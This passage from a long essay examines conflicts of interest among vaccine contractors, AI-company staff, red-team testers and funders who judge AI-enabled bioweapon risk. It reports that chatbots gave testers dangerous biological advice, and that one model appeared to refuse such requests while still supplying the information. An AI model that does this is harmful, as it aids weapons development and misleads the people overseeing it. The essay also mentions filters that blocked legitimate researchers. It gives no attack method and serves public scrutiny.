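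The specialists at the Livermore workshop did not settle the matter either. In the session on terrorism, participants judged that a usable biological weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI. Yet the workshop's main conclusions include the statement that "technical barriers seem low" and that the near absence of biological attacks has no good explanation. If the barriers are low, attackers must have held back for other reasons, and the history of failed programmes is less reassuring than its scholars suppose.

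### Who changed their minds

The clearest change of mind by a named specialist came before the AI debate and went towards the thesis. When Amesh Adalja, an infectious-disease physician, lectured on biological weapons, audiences would ask why nobody had carried out a large attack if the process was so easy. He already answered that it took tacit knowledge, but found this answer unsatisfying. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) wrote that he had never appreciated how limiting the "standard narrative" was until he read Ouagrham-Gormley's book. His testimony deserves some weight because someone who lectures on a threat gains little by admitting that he had accepted too simple an account of it, but it concerns the historical record, not AI.

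Movement in the other direction is easier to see in institutions. In 2024 Axios listed RAND among the institutions whose experts said that current language models did not increase the risk of a biological weapon. By the end of 2025 RAND had published Brent and McKelvey's paper. The models had improved in between, and the experts may have been different people, so this is not evidence that any individual changed position.

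Some who now reject the thesis concede that it used to be right. Introducing an interview with Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that experts who cited tacit knowledge as a barrier had been correct so far, but that their reassurance was "crumbling". He pointed to a virology test and to scientists' use of AI to design the genomes of working viruses that infect only bacteria. Wiblin and Ouagrham-Gormley can therefore agree about the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, and differ only on whether a model that gives good advice can replace a colleague in the same lab.

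## Biodefense contractors and government laboratories

If biological weapons are as hard to make as Ouagrham-Gormley believes, governments need fewer defences against them. That would be bad for biodefense contractors, which sell governments drugs, vaccines and equipment to prepare for an attack. Their stake is easier to measure than a virologist's or a diplomat's, because audits and company accounts record what governments buy.

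### A market with one main buyer

Hardly anyone buys a smallpox vaccine privately, since the last reported case was in 1977. In the United States the main customer is the federal government, which keeps emergency supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is supposed to fill the stockpile. Experts from several agencies review the stock every year and recommend which products to hold and how much of each. The department then buys what its budget allows.

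A company with an excellent product may still sell nothing if officials do not take the threat seriously. Once they do, sales can continue for decades because the products expire and need replacing. One anthrax vaccine lasts four years, though testing can sometimes extend its expiration date.

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief money. About three-quarters went to products against anthrax and smallpox. Officials told GAO that these diseases had long been priorities, that fewer products against other threats were ready to buy, and that large stocks need regular replacement. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that much of the spending is based on old judgments of threat, so a new worry such as AI may take years to affect it.

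Some of these products also have only one supplier. GAO found that four anthrax and smallpox products from a single manufacturer had cost $1.7 billion, more than a third of the total. GAO's account does not name the manufacturer, but the description fits Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company that sells products against both diseases. An official review in 2016 had prioritized the four products to keep their production lines active. Rivals have little financial reason to develop alternatives for such a small market, so the government depends heavily on the company too.

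### Emergent and the anthrax vaccine

In the early 2000s, Emergent made the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government wanted a vaccine that needed fewer doses and had fewer side effects. In 2004 it gave a rival, VaxGen, an $877 million contract for 75 million doses.

CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007) summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of Emergent's lobbying against VaxGen's anthrax vaccine contract. Emergent's managers saw the contract as a threat to the company's existence. Between 2004 and June 2007, Emergent paid $5.29 million to 52 lobbyists, including a former senior HHS official and two former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney. The lobbyists argued that civilians were at risk without a stockpile and that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver. They also warned that Emergent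 might stop making its own vaccine if the government did not buy some for civilians.

HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract in December 2006 and gave Emergent a $400 million contract for 18.75 million doses in September 2007. The department blamed VaxGen's "poor performance", and the new vaccine did have a serious fault: an additive meant to strengthen it had weakened it. Phillip Russell, a vaccine specialist and former biodefense official, said that politics had driven the decision and that VaxGen would probably have solved the problem with a little more time. He had backed the project in government, so he had a record to defend, but he had not advised or lobbied for either company since leaving. The lobbying probably made officials less patient with the fault.

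Emergent's position grew stronger after that. Powers (2011), in *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*, reported a five-year order for up to 44.75 million doses. The company spent more than $3.2 million on lobbying that year, according to Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine*. A decade later, The New York Times reported in *U.S. Bet Big on Covid Vaccine Manufacturer Even as Problems Mounted* that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's half-billion-dollar annual budget for most of the 2010s. This share is not directly comparable with GAO's, which covers different years and includes additional funds and smallpox products.

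The New York Times found that the financial interests of Emergent and some other biotech companies had largely driven the stockpile's budget decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. Officials were supposed to base those decisions on how best to save lives. Annual expert reviews might have limited the companies' influence, but GAO found that HHS, after reorganising the expert group, completed none to guide its purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 and relied on older reviews and its own discretion.

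The COVID-19 pandemic damaged Emergent's reputation, but the government kept contracting with the company. Emergent's Baltimore factory was the main US site for making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. *US bet big on COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer, even as problems mounted*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Press Democrat, reported that the factory had made about 150 million doses, none of them usable because regulators had not yet certified the factory. Emergent also had to destroy up to 15 million doses' worth of one vaccine after it was contaminated with the other. The government later awarded Emergent nearly $400 million for 18 months of anthrax vaccine production, according to Endpoints News' *Emergent lands another big money contract from BARDA for anthrax*.

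### Has AI brought in more orders?

Emergent BioSolutions stresses the danger of biological attack, as one would expect of a company in its position. In describing the company's strategy, *Emergent Annual Report 2025* mentions communications "intended to elevate awareness of biological threats". Some of these communications now feature AI.

Emergent BioSolutions (2025) commissioned a survey of 252 "policy opinion leaders", including government affairs executives, commentators and advocacy leaders, and published the results in October. Of these respondents, 65% agreed that a biological attack on the United States was becoming more likely. But 60% said the same about nuclear threats, and the margin of error was about six points, so the survey is better evidence of general anxiety than of special concern about biology. Respondents also did not need to know anything about pathogens to take part.

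In the survey announcement, Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who later reacted strongly to Anthropic's report, said that biological weapons were relatively cheap and easy to produce, "especially today with the enabler of artificial intelligence". He called for stockpiles and for partnerships to develop vaccines quickly. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Emergent paid him, and someone with his background could easily have reached this view on his own. His statement shows that he was alarmed about AI almost a year before he read Anthropic's evidence.

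In August 2026 Emergent BioSolutions (2026) drew on concerns about AI in an announcement that quoted the June open letter on DNA screening. The letter warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might erode. Joe Papa, Emergent's chief executive, called it "a very clear signal" that new technologies were transforming the threat. The announcement omitted the letter's statement that the evidence was mixed. The DNA checks called for in the letter would not increase a vaccine company's sales. Emergent then promoted its newer anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus, citing its use after an outbreak among cattle in Wyoming.

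So far the warnings do not seem to have paid off. Emergent has a ten-year contract to supply smallpox vaccine, worth up to about $2 billion if the government takes up every annual option. The annual report gives the value of each option:

| Year | Smallpox vaccine option |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $176 million |
| 2021 | $182 million |
| 2022 | none |
| 2023 | $120 million |
| 2024 | $100 million |
| 2025 | $56 million |

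Contract changes for Cyfendus were worth about $80 million in 2024, and contract actions came to $30 million in 2025. Emergent has also sold two factories in Baltimore and closed another in Rockville. The decline is evidence against the idea that a contractor can turn concern about AI into sales at will. It does not prove that AI has had no effect, because orders depend on existing stocks and the timing of contracts as well as on perceived threats.

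Some concerns about AI could help Emergent's business, while others could hurt it. Most of its biodefense products protect against known agents such as anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile becomes more valuable if AI mainly helps unskilled people obtain those agents. But if AI helps experts design new ones, vaccines against the known agents become less useful, and a government might prefer to spend its money on companies that can develop a treatment within weeks. One would therefore expect Emergent to emphasise known agents, and its August announcement largely does, although it also mentions synthetic biology. Weber's statement fits the company's interest less well, because he also wanted defences against "bioengineered or novel threats".

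Demand for defences against biological threats may grow. The National Academies are planning a study of how to speed up the development of countermeasures against threats designed with AI.

### AI companies as suppliers of defences

AI companies have also begun to offer governments tools for biodefense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* story from August 2026, reports that OpenAI aims to give officials access to Rosalind, a special version of GPT for biological defence. In July 2025 the company invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters to discuss how its systems could help. Around the same time, its researchers concluded that its models were close to "high" capability in biology, the level at which OpenAI thinks they could significantly increase existing risks. OpenAI therefore gives the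 government both an estimate of the danger and a product to defend against it. (The *Post* disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

This is convenient for OpenAI, but the two positions are consistent, since much of the biology involved is dual-use. Someone who expects attackers to benefit from AI has good reason to want defenders to have it first. One Pentagon project already uses AI to analyse billions of small changes to antibodies, partly to prepare for new variants of the coronavirus.

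A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which remedies it recommends. A company that sells AI for defence has little reason to ask whether delaying a dangerous model would be cheaper than paying for protection against it. Emergent has no reason to ask this, since it sells vaccines whether or not anyone delays the model.

### Laboratories that assess the threat

Government laboratories can be in a similar position when they both advise on the threat and receive money to counter it. Lawrence Livermore's March 2026 workshop offers a small test. If the laboratory's stake shaped the discussion, one would expect participants to have rated the threat highly and recommended more work for national laboratories.

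Buchanan and colleagues report that participants recommended a larger role for the national laboratories, which speakers praised as "uniquely valuable institutions" that could connect government, industry and science. Participants wanted the laboratories, AI companies and agencies to work together on better screening and modelling. They also complained about the boom-and-bust cycle of biodefense research funding. Many argued that AI might be the only plausible way for defenders to keep up with attackers.

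Their view of the threat fits the prediction less well. They expected the risk of bioterrorism to stay relatively low for the foreseeable future and generally thought that emerging technologies made the United States safer. They also said that there were probably too many high-containment laboratories, a view that could conflict with the interests of their host, a national laboratory that works on biodefense. But many of them came from universities, companies and other parts of government, so they were not speaking for the laboratory. A low risk of terrorism also does not weaken the case for defences against hostile states.

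### Alarm without matching budgets

The US record since 2025 suggests that alarm about AI does not reliably bring in money for biodefense. The Trump administration has repeatedly warned about the danger but weakened the White House biosecurity team it inherited. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a small, changing group replaced the specialists, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-time employee from RAND. The administration also removed all the staff from the White House pandemic office, which it revived only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Former officials said it had closed the National Security Council's health security unit and broken up parts of the intelligence and homeland security offices that dealt with biological threats. These losses began early in Trump's second term, well before the Inquirer's story appeared.

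The article also cites two budget analyses by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington. One found that biosecurity spending across several departments had peaked in 2024 and fallen slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration was proposing further cuts. The other concluded that Trump's latest budget request did not match what his administration said about biosecurity.

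The council also has a stake, because it works on these threats and Weber is one of its senior fellows. This gives it a reason to call for more money, but anyone with access to the budget documents can check its totals. Crystal Grant, one of its researchers, also sounded less alarmed about AI than one would expect from someone campaigning for funding. She told the *Post* that "the ultimate fears are a ways out", but added that this left time to prepare.

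The former officials spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. They may also want to defend the system they worked in. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and called the Biden-era policy on DNA screening inadequate, but did not answer questions about staffing.

Even when officials accept that a threat is serious, defenses against it do not always get funding. GAO found that in July 2021 the Strategic National Stockpile held less than the recommended quantity of most products, which HHS officials attributed to tight budgets. The cuts since 2025 are stronger evidence, because they came while concern about AI was growing.

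However, specialists may still hope that raising the alarm will bring in funding, and those whose budgets are shrinking have more reason to raise it. By August 2026, Washington was also showing signs of greater interest. OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico had reported a new White House initiative. If budgets recover, some of the people who issued warnings while budgets were being cut will benefit.

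### The industry's case for lobbying

An Emergent spokeswoman told the *Los Angeles Times* that the company's lobbying campaign against VaxGen "ultimately served the national interest", because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians.

Manufacturers have a serious economic argument for seeking government contracts. Protection against an epidemic is a public good, so people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, and private customers will not buy enough of it. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade the government to buy or close the factory, and a closed vaccine factory takes years to replace. The Federation of American Scientists said that VaxGen, which was to be paid only on delivery, lost about $175 million of its own money when HHS cancelled its contract, and that this kind of risk was why no large drug company had bid. The government accepted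 part of the manufacturers' argument when its 2016 review gave priority to products whose production lines might otherwise have stopped.

This justifies a supplier telling officials what a vaccine costs, how long it takes to make and what will happen if orders stop, because officials need this information and may not be able to get it elsewhere. It does much less to justify Emergent's attacks on its rival, VaxGen. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Emergent and its allies in Congress ridiculed VaxGen and questioned the competence or motives of officials who supported the new vaccine. A government that wants to keep a factory open can also pay for that directly, after independent experts have decided how much protection the country needs. The experts' assessment requires the annual reviews that HHS allowed to lapse.

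### Lobbying and estimates of AI-bio risk

Emergent still lobbies regularly. Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks official disclosures, lists $1.4 million in lobbying by the company for the last three quarters of 2025. The subjects included money for the stockpile and for the agency that funds countermeasure development, as well as Emergent's overdose treatment business. According to ProPublica, an outside firm lobbied for Emergent on the same preparedness law and stockpile funding in late 2023.

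This is good evidence that contractors try to influence what the government buys, and the investigations of 2007 and 2021 suggest that they have sometimes succeeded. There is no evidence that a contractor has shaped any estimate of AI-bio risk. The investigations and GAO's audit concern purchases of vaccines and drugs, mostly made before chatbots existed. In the VaxGen dispute, the government had already decided that it needed 75 million doses, and the companies were fighting mainly over who would supply them.

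Emergent's announcements suggest that the company is using the debate over AI, which other people started, to promote products it was already selling, rather than influencing the debate itself. The announcements' claims about AI come from Weber, from a European health official and from the signatories of the DNA letter, and the company adds no estimate of its own.

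## Biosecurity specialists who work for AI companies

Unlike Emergent, which took its claims about AI from other people, AI companies themselves estimate the danger that their models will help someone make biological weapons. They employ or pay many of the specialists who help them do it. Employees draw a salary and often own some of the company, outside testers earn a fee, and researchers elsewhere may get free use of a model. All of them have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, but employees usually have the most to lose.

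### What the jobs pay

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. The subjects ranged from nuclear weapons to financial scams, so the count doesn't show how many of the jobs involved biology. Konrad's *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (2026) had noted similar advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in January, and added that such companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts.

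The posts that do concern biology require quite different people. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads attempts to get dangerous biological help out of the company's models, and needs at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* runs the safeguards against such misuse. OpenAI wanted a machine learning expert for this post and listed knowledge of biosecurity only as "nice to have". The *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* advises on product launches and works with the teams that bring products to market.

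Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026) post requires a current or recent top-secret clearance, and Anthropic prefers candidates who have worked on biotechnology in government. The job combines biosecurity with promoting American competitiveness in biotechnology, so the same person would warn officials about AI in biology and encourage them to use it. Anthropic also advertised for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), and OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*.

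| Post | Company | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety red teaming specialist | OpenAI | $158,400–$320,000 |
| Biosecurity policy manager | OpenAI | $261,000–$290,000 |
| Researcher, biological and chemical risks | OpenAI | $310,000–$460,000 |
| Research lead, chemical and biological risk | OpenAI | $460,000 |
| Biological safety research scientist | Anthropic | $300,000–$320,000 |
| National security policy lead, biotech | Anthropic | $295,000–$345,000 |

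OpenAI offers equity on top of the salary in all four of its posts but doesn't state how much. Anthropic advertises that it will match equity that employees donate, for example in its listing for *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*. OpenAI's research lead earns at least as much as anyone else in the table, although the post doesn't require a background in biosecurity.

Axios concluded that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government". Job advertisements show what companies want, but not who took the jobs or where those people worked before. Specialists may also have left government for reasons other than pay. The Trump administration had removed much of the federal biosecurity staff, so specialists who wanted to stay in public service had fewer posts to choose from.

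### Who has moved

The largest count of people moving to AI companies comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group wants to keep them out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration and sees the hiring as a way for companies to win weak regulation and government contracts. The article names 13 people and describes none of them as working on biology. Tarun Chhabra, for example, went from the National Security Council to Anthropic, and Sasha Baker went from the Defense Department and the council to OpenAI's national security policy team.

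Other prominent recruits are also generalists. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026 and now leads Anthropic's global affairs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation at Carnegie. Anthropic also notes that he has been a judge, worked at Stanford and served under three presidents. Matt Clifford, formerly the British prime minister's AI adviser, leads the company's international affairs.

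Calvin Zhang's work is closer to the dispute over uplift. In February 2026, while he was at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, he and colleagues published a study of whether language models help novices with dual-use biology tasks on a computer. He has been a research programme manager at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times. Each such move leaves fewer people who can measure uplift and are not paid by a company that sells the models, though it does not discredit their earlier work.

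These few cases show that AI companies have hired people who know how governments make security decisions, and such people may affect policy on AI-bio risk more than a microbiologist on a safety team. They do not show that AI companies have hired away most biosecurity specialists.

### Testers and the companies that pay them

In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported on a small group of specialists who consult for AI companies and test whether the companies' chatbots will give dangerous answers. One was David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University. According to SFist's summary of the story, a chatbot gave him advice on a hypothetical attack that included steps he had not asked about. The company added safeguards after his test, but Relman judged them insufficient.

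This statement goes against his interest, because a consultant who publicly faults a client's repairs may not be hired again. Relman is also a Stanford professor, so he could do without the work, and a biosecurity expert can gain authority by warning of danger. But he has not claimed more than the evidence supports. In a *Financial Times* article that *The Irish Times* reprinted as *Artificial intelligence*, he acknowledged that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, although he thought they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

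MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that he shared dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He wants AI companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," he told the *Times*. That may be true, but it also supports hiring experts. His fees do not explain his alarm well, however, because a company would rather have a consultant report such answers privately.

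Companies also commission outside organisations to evaluate their models. The Irish Times names two, SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. SecureBio says that a company usually pays for the evaluation of its models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. In April 2026 SecureBio nevertheless published an assessment which found that, on several tests, the model appeared to refuse dangerous requests but still supplied the information. Another part of SecureBio was then waiting for a decision on a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio benefits from telling this story, but it published the criticism before the grant was certain, which is good evidence that the money had not stopped its evaluators from criticising the model.

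Red Queen Bio has a closer financial tie to an AI company. *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025) reports that OpenAI led the first major funding round for the firm, which designs defences against AI-enabled biological threats. An evaluator that depends on fees can look for other clients, but a firm cannot easily replace a leading investor. If Red Queen Bio tests OpenAI's models, readers of the results should know about the investment.

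OpenAI also offers $50,000 to vetted applicants who can break its biological safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. The bounty gives testers a reason to find problems, whereas a consultant may hope to please the client. But OpenAI decides who may take part, and its staff judge how serious a submission is before anyone gets an award.

Even an independent tester would have to rely heavily on judgment. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the *Financial Times* that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said detecting a jump in biological capability would typically require slow, expensive laboratory experiments. Evaluators therefore rely on questions, written plans and harmless substitute tasks, and then infer how much the results matter. An evaluator's own interests could affect that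 inference even if every test result is accurate.

### Free models and the UK laboratory

Some specialists receive access to AI models rather than money. OpenAI's programme started on 29 May 2026, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. Vetted developers who are building defences, such as outbreak detection systems, can use the company's Rosalind model for free. The partners named in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on epidemic vaccines.

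Lawrence Livermore, another partner, is examining how OpenAI's tools could help it develop medical countermeasures. Participants at the laboratory's workshop in March had recommended that national laboratories and AI companies work together, though nothing suggests they had this partnership in mind. If Livermore holds another workshop on AI and biological weapons, its hosts will be collaborating with one of the companies under discussion.

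OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* encourages recipients to publish early and gives priority to projects that will share their results widely, which reduces one concern about gifts of model access. A scientist whose whole project depends on the model would still find it awkward to criticise its supplier. That scientist will also learn where the model fails, which someone without access might never discover.

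The British government announced a much larger arrangement in October 2026, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the official description, the lab will have £100 million of public money. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing power and credits for its models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access to its models and technical support.

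Two-thirds of the headline total comes from AI companies, mostly as credits for their own products. Credits probably cost a company less to provide than their face value, and scientists who build their tools around a model may later become paying customers. The companies' £200 million is worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash, because the lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist or buy equipment.

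Clifford praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*. He might also have praised it as a government adviser, but he now represents one of the lab's main suppliers. The conflict is less serious because deciding whether these companies' models are dangerous is the job of the separate AI Security Institute, which will receive another £120 million from the government, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Ministers may still ask the new lab's experts about AI-bio risk. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but has not yet published details of the committee.

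### What a job at an AI company predicts

Working for an AI company gives a biosecurity specialist reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk. The job exists because the company takes the threat seriously, so an employee who decided that chatbots add nothing to it would be arguing against their own job. Warnings can also advertise a model's power. But an employee's equity is worth more when the company sells more, and calling a model too dangerous to release could lower its value.

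Confidentiality makes it harder for specialists to take a disagreement outside the company. OpenAI's advertisement for the red-teaming specialist includes a duty to protect non-public information. Most companies impose a similar duty, and in biology it may also keep hazardous details from spreading. But it also means that outsiders usually learn what the company decided and not which of its experts objected.

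Together, these pressures favour the conclusion that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards but safe enough to sell once it has them. An employee who believes this can keep their job and the value of their shares. That stake would do much less to explain an employee's claim that a model should stay off the market even with safeguards, or that the company was wasting its money on biological safety.

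### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided in May 2025 that it could release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, a convenient conclusion for the company. It called the safeguards a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included filters that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information.

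Anthropic explained its evidence that September. In its trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts, whom the company does not name, graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Within a year, Claude had also improved from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting.

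These results justify concern about written advice, but the evidence from laboratory work was much weaker. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and the company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many specialists believe. However, the tasks were fairly basic and may have been too easy to reveal any benefit from Claude. If novices can succeed without a chatbot, that is worrying, but it does not show that Claude makes them more dangerous.

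Anthropic described AI-bio risk as low in probability and high in impact, and acknowledged "healthy debate" among its staff about its size. This uncertainty seems genuine, because a company that only wanted to advertise a dangerously capable model would have had little reason to mention the debate or the pilot. A neutral expert with the same evidence might also have recommended releasing the model with extra safeguards, so the decision cannot show whether a professional stake influenced anyone.

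The decision does show that concern about biology could burden a product, since the filters took work to build and could frustrate legitimate customers. But Anthropic still sold the model, so it leaves open what would happen if the company's specialists wanted to stop a release altogether.

### Later judgments about biological risk

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model it treated as having "High" biological capability, and the company added safeguards before selling it. The two companies could have reached the same judgment because their models were improving at about the same rate. But OpenAI also had less to lose commercially by announcing such a capable model once Anthropic had done so.

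The companies sounded more reassuring when outsiders found the problem. In response to the tests by Relman, Esvelt and others, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Their response can be consistent with their earlier warnings, since a model may be dangerous even if a particular answer is not. But it is also what one would expect from companies with a commercial interest, because a warning from an outsider suggests that a safeguard has failed, while a company that issues the same warning with a new safeguard looks responsible.

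Claude Fable 5's safeguards annoyed the biologists Anthropic wanted as customers, because the model passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the filters so that they wrongly blocked about 85% fewer questions, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the company wanted more researchers to be able to use the model to develop treatments.

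The change helped sales, but it also addressed a fair complaint. A filter can stop blocking coursework without becoming weaker against weapons research. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests get through the new filter compared with the old one, which the 85% figure does not measure.

### The case for working inside

Specialists have good reasons to take these jobs. Only the companies can see how people use their models. Esvelt can question a public chatbot, but he cannot see who else has asked it the same thing. Anthropic's September report on misuse depended on records that no university or government laboratory had. Companies also control access to versions of their models without safeguards, which evaluators need to measure the most a model can do.

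An employee can also change a product before anyone uses it. OpenAI's biosecurity policy manager helps decide which biological questions the company's models should answer and who should qualify for special access. An academic who wanted the same changes would have to persuade the company or wait for a law. Axios points out that companies are leading on safeguards because the United States has no coherent system of regulation. A specialist who expects AI to make biological attacks easier could reasonably believe that no other job would reduce the risk as much.

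This is a much better argument for taking the job than for relying on the company's conclusions. If the decisive evidence is inside the company, outsiders need someone who can see it without owning shares or fearing dismissal. Government evaluators come closest. Anthropic has let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test its models before release. But it did so voluntarily, so they also depend on the company's permission. Their experience also makes them obvious candidates for jobs there.

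## Philanthropic funding of biosecurity research

Researchers who want to study AI-bio risk without taking a salary from an AI company often need a foundation grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has been an especially important funder for them. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff of its own. It works through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

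A biosecurity programme that depends on philanthropic money does well as long as its funder believes a catastrophic attack is possible and research can help prevent it. This stake is a clearer reason to expect alarm about AI from the programme than a virologist's or an AI company's stake is to expect it from them, because a finding that AI adds little to the danger gives the funder a reason to spend its money elsewhere.

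### How the grants built up a field

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by asking how much harm a problem does, how little philanthropic money it attracts and what additional money could achieve. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that advances in synthetic biology "will increase the risk of novel bioweapons". A sceptical applicant would have to start by disputing that premise, which applicants who share it can take for granted.

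Jaime Yassif led the organisation's biosecurity work before she became a vice-president of NTI. According to her NTI biography, she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, which "rebuilt the field". The grants paid for new programmes at several leading think tanks, training for future leaders and new work in China and India. They also supported a pandemic exercise called Clade X, an index of countries' health security and a new discussion of "global catastrophic biological risks". An official biography will be generous to its subject, but this one also shows why critics worry, since the same grants supported the institutions, the people and the idea they went on to study.

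In 2023 Open Philanthropy also funded NTI's biosecurity programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. The grant put former colleagues on both sides of an application, though nothing suggests that it was improper.

RAND received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave it $14 million, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, assigned to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, and a later gift of $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The three gifts total $30.5 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

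Open Philanthropy has funded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Tom Inglesby and Jassi Pannu work, since at least 2019, when it gave the center a grant for work on biosecurity and global catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*). A much smaller grant of $86,981 helped early-career professionals work on health security policy. In 2024 the funder also gave $141,222 for a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, which criticised the Trump administration's cuts in its budget analyses. Small grants like these can matter a great deal because they help determine who gets a first job in the field.

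### The charge against the funder

Critics say that a single funder concerned with extreme risks has chosen both what biosecurity researchers study and who does the research. They also point to the funder's financial ties to Anthropic.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised a Politico story about RAND's part in President Biden's order on AI, which required companies to report on their most advanced models. The article stressed RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy. A RAND spokesman replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research.

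The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the second complaint. Before joining RAND, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked in the Biden White House and hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Around the time the two men entered government, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Buchanan became known as an architect of restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

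The individual ties are better supported than the conclusion critics draw from them. The funder's grant pages confirm the payments to RAND, and Coefficient Giving describes Moskovitz and Tuna as its founding partners. The Examiner is the source for the CSET total and Moskovitz's investment. But the policy in that story concerned computer chips, and Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan joined the White House. The Examiner concedes that his ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his opinions. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

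In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, the amount it can give away will rise and fall with Anthropic's value, so the charity will have a conflict instead. As with Anthropic's own stake, it is hard to say which opinion about biology such a conflict would favour.

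### Three replies

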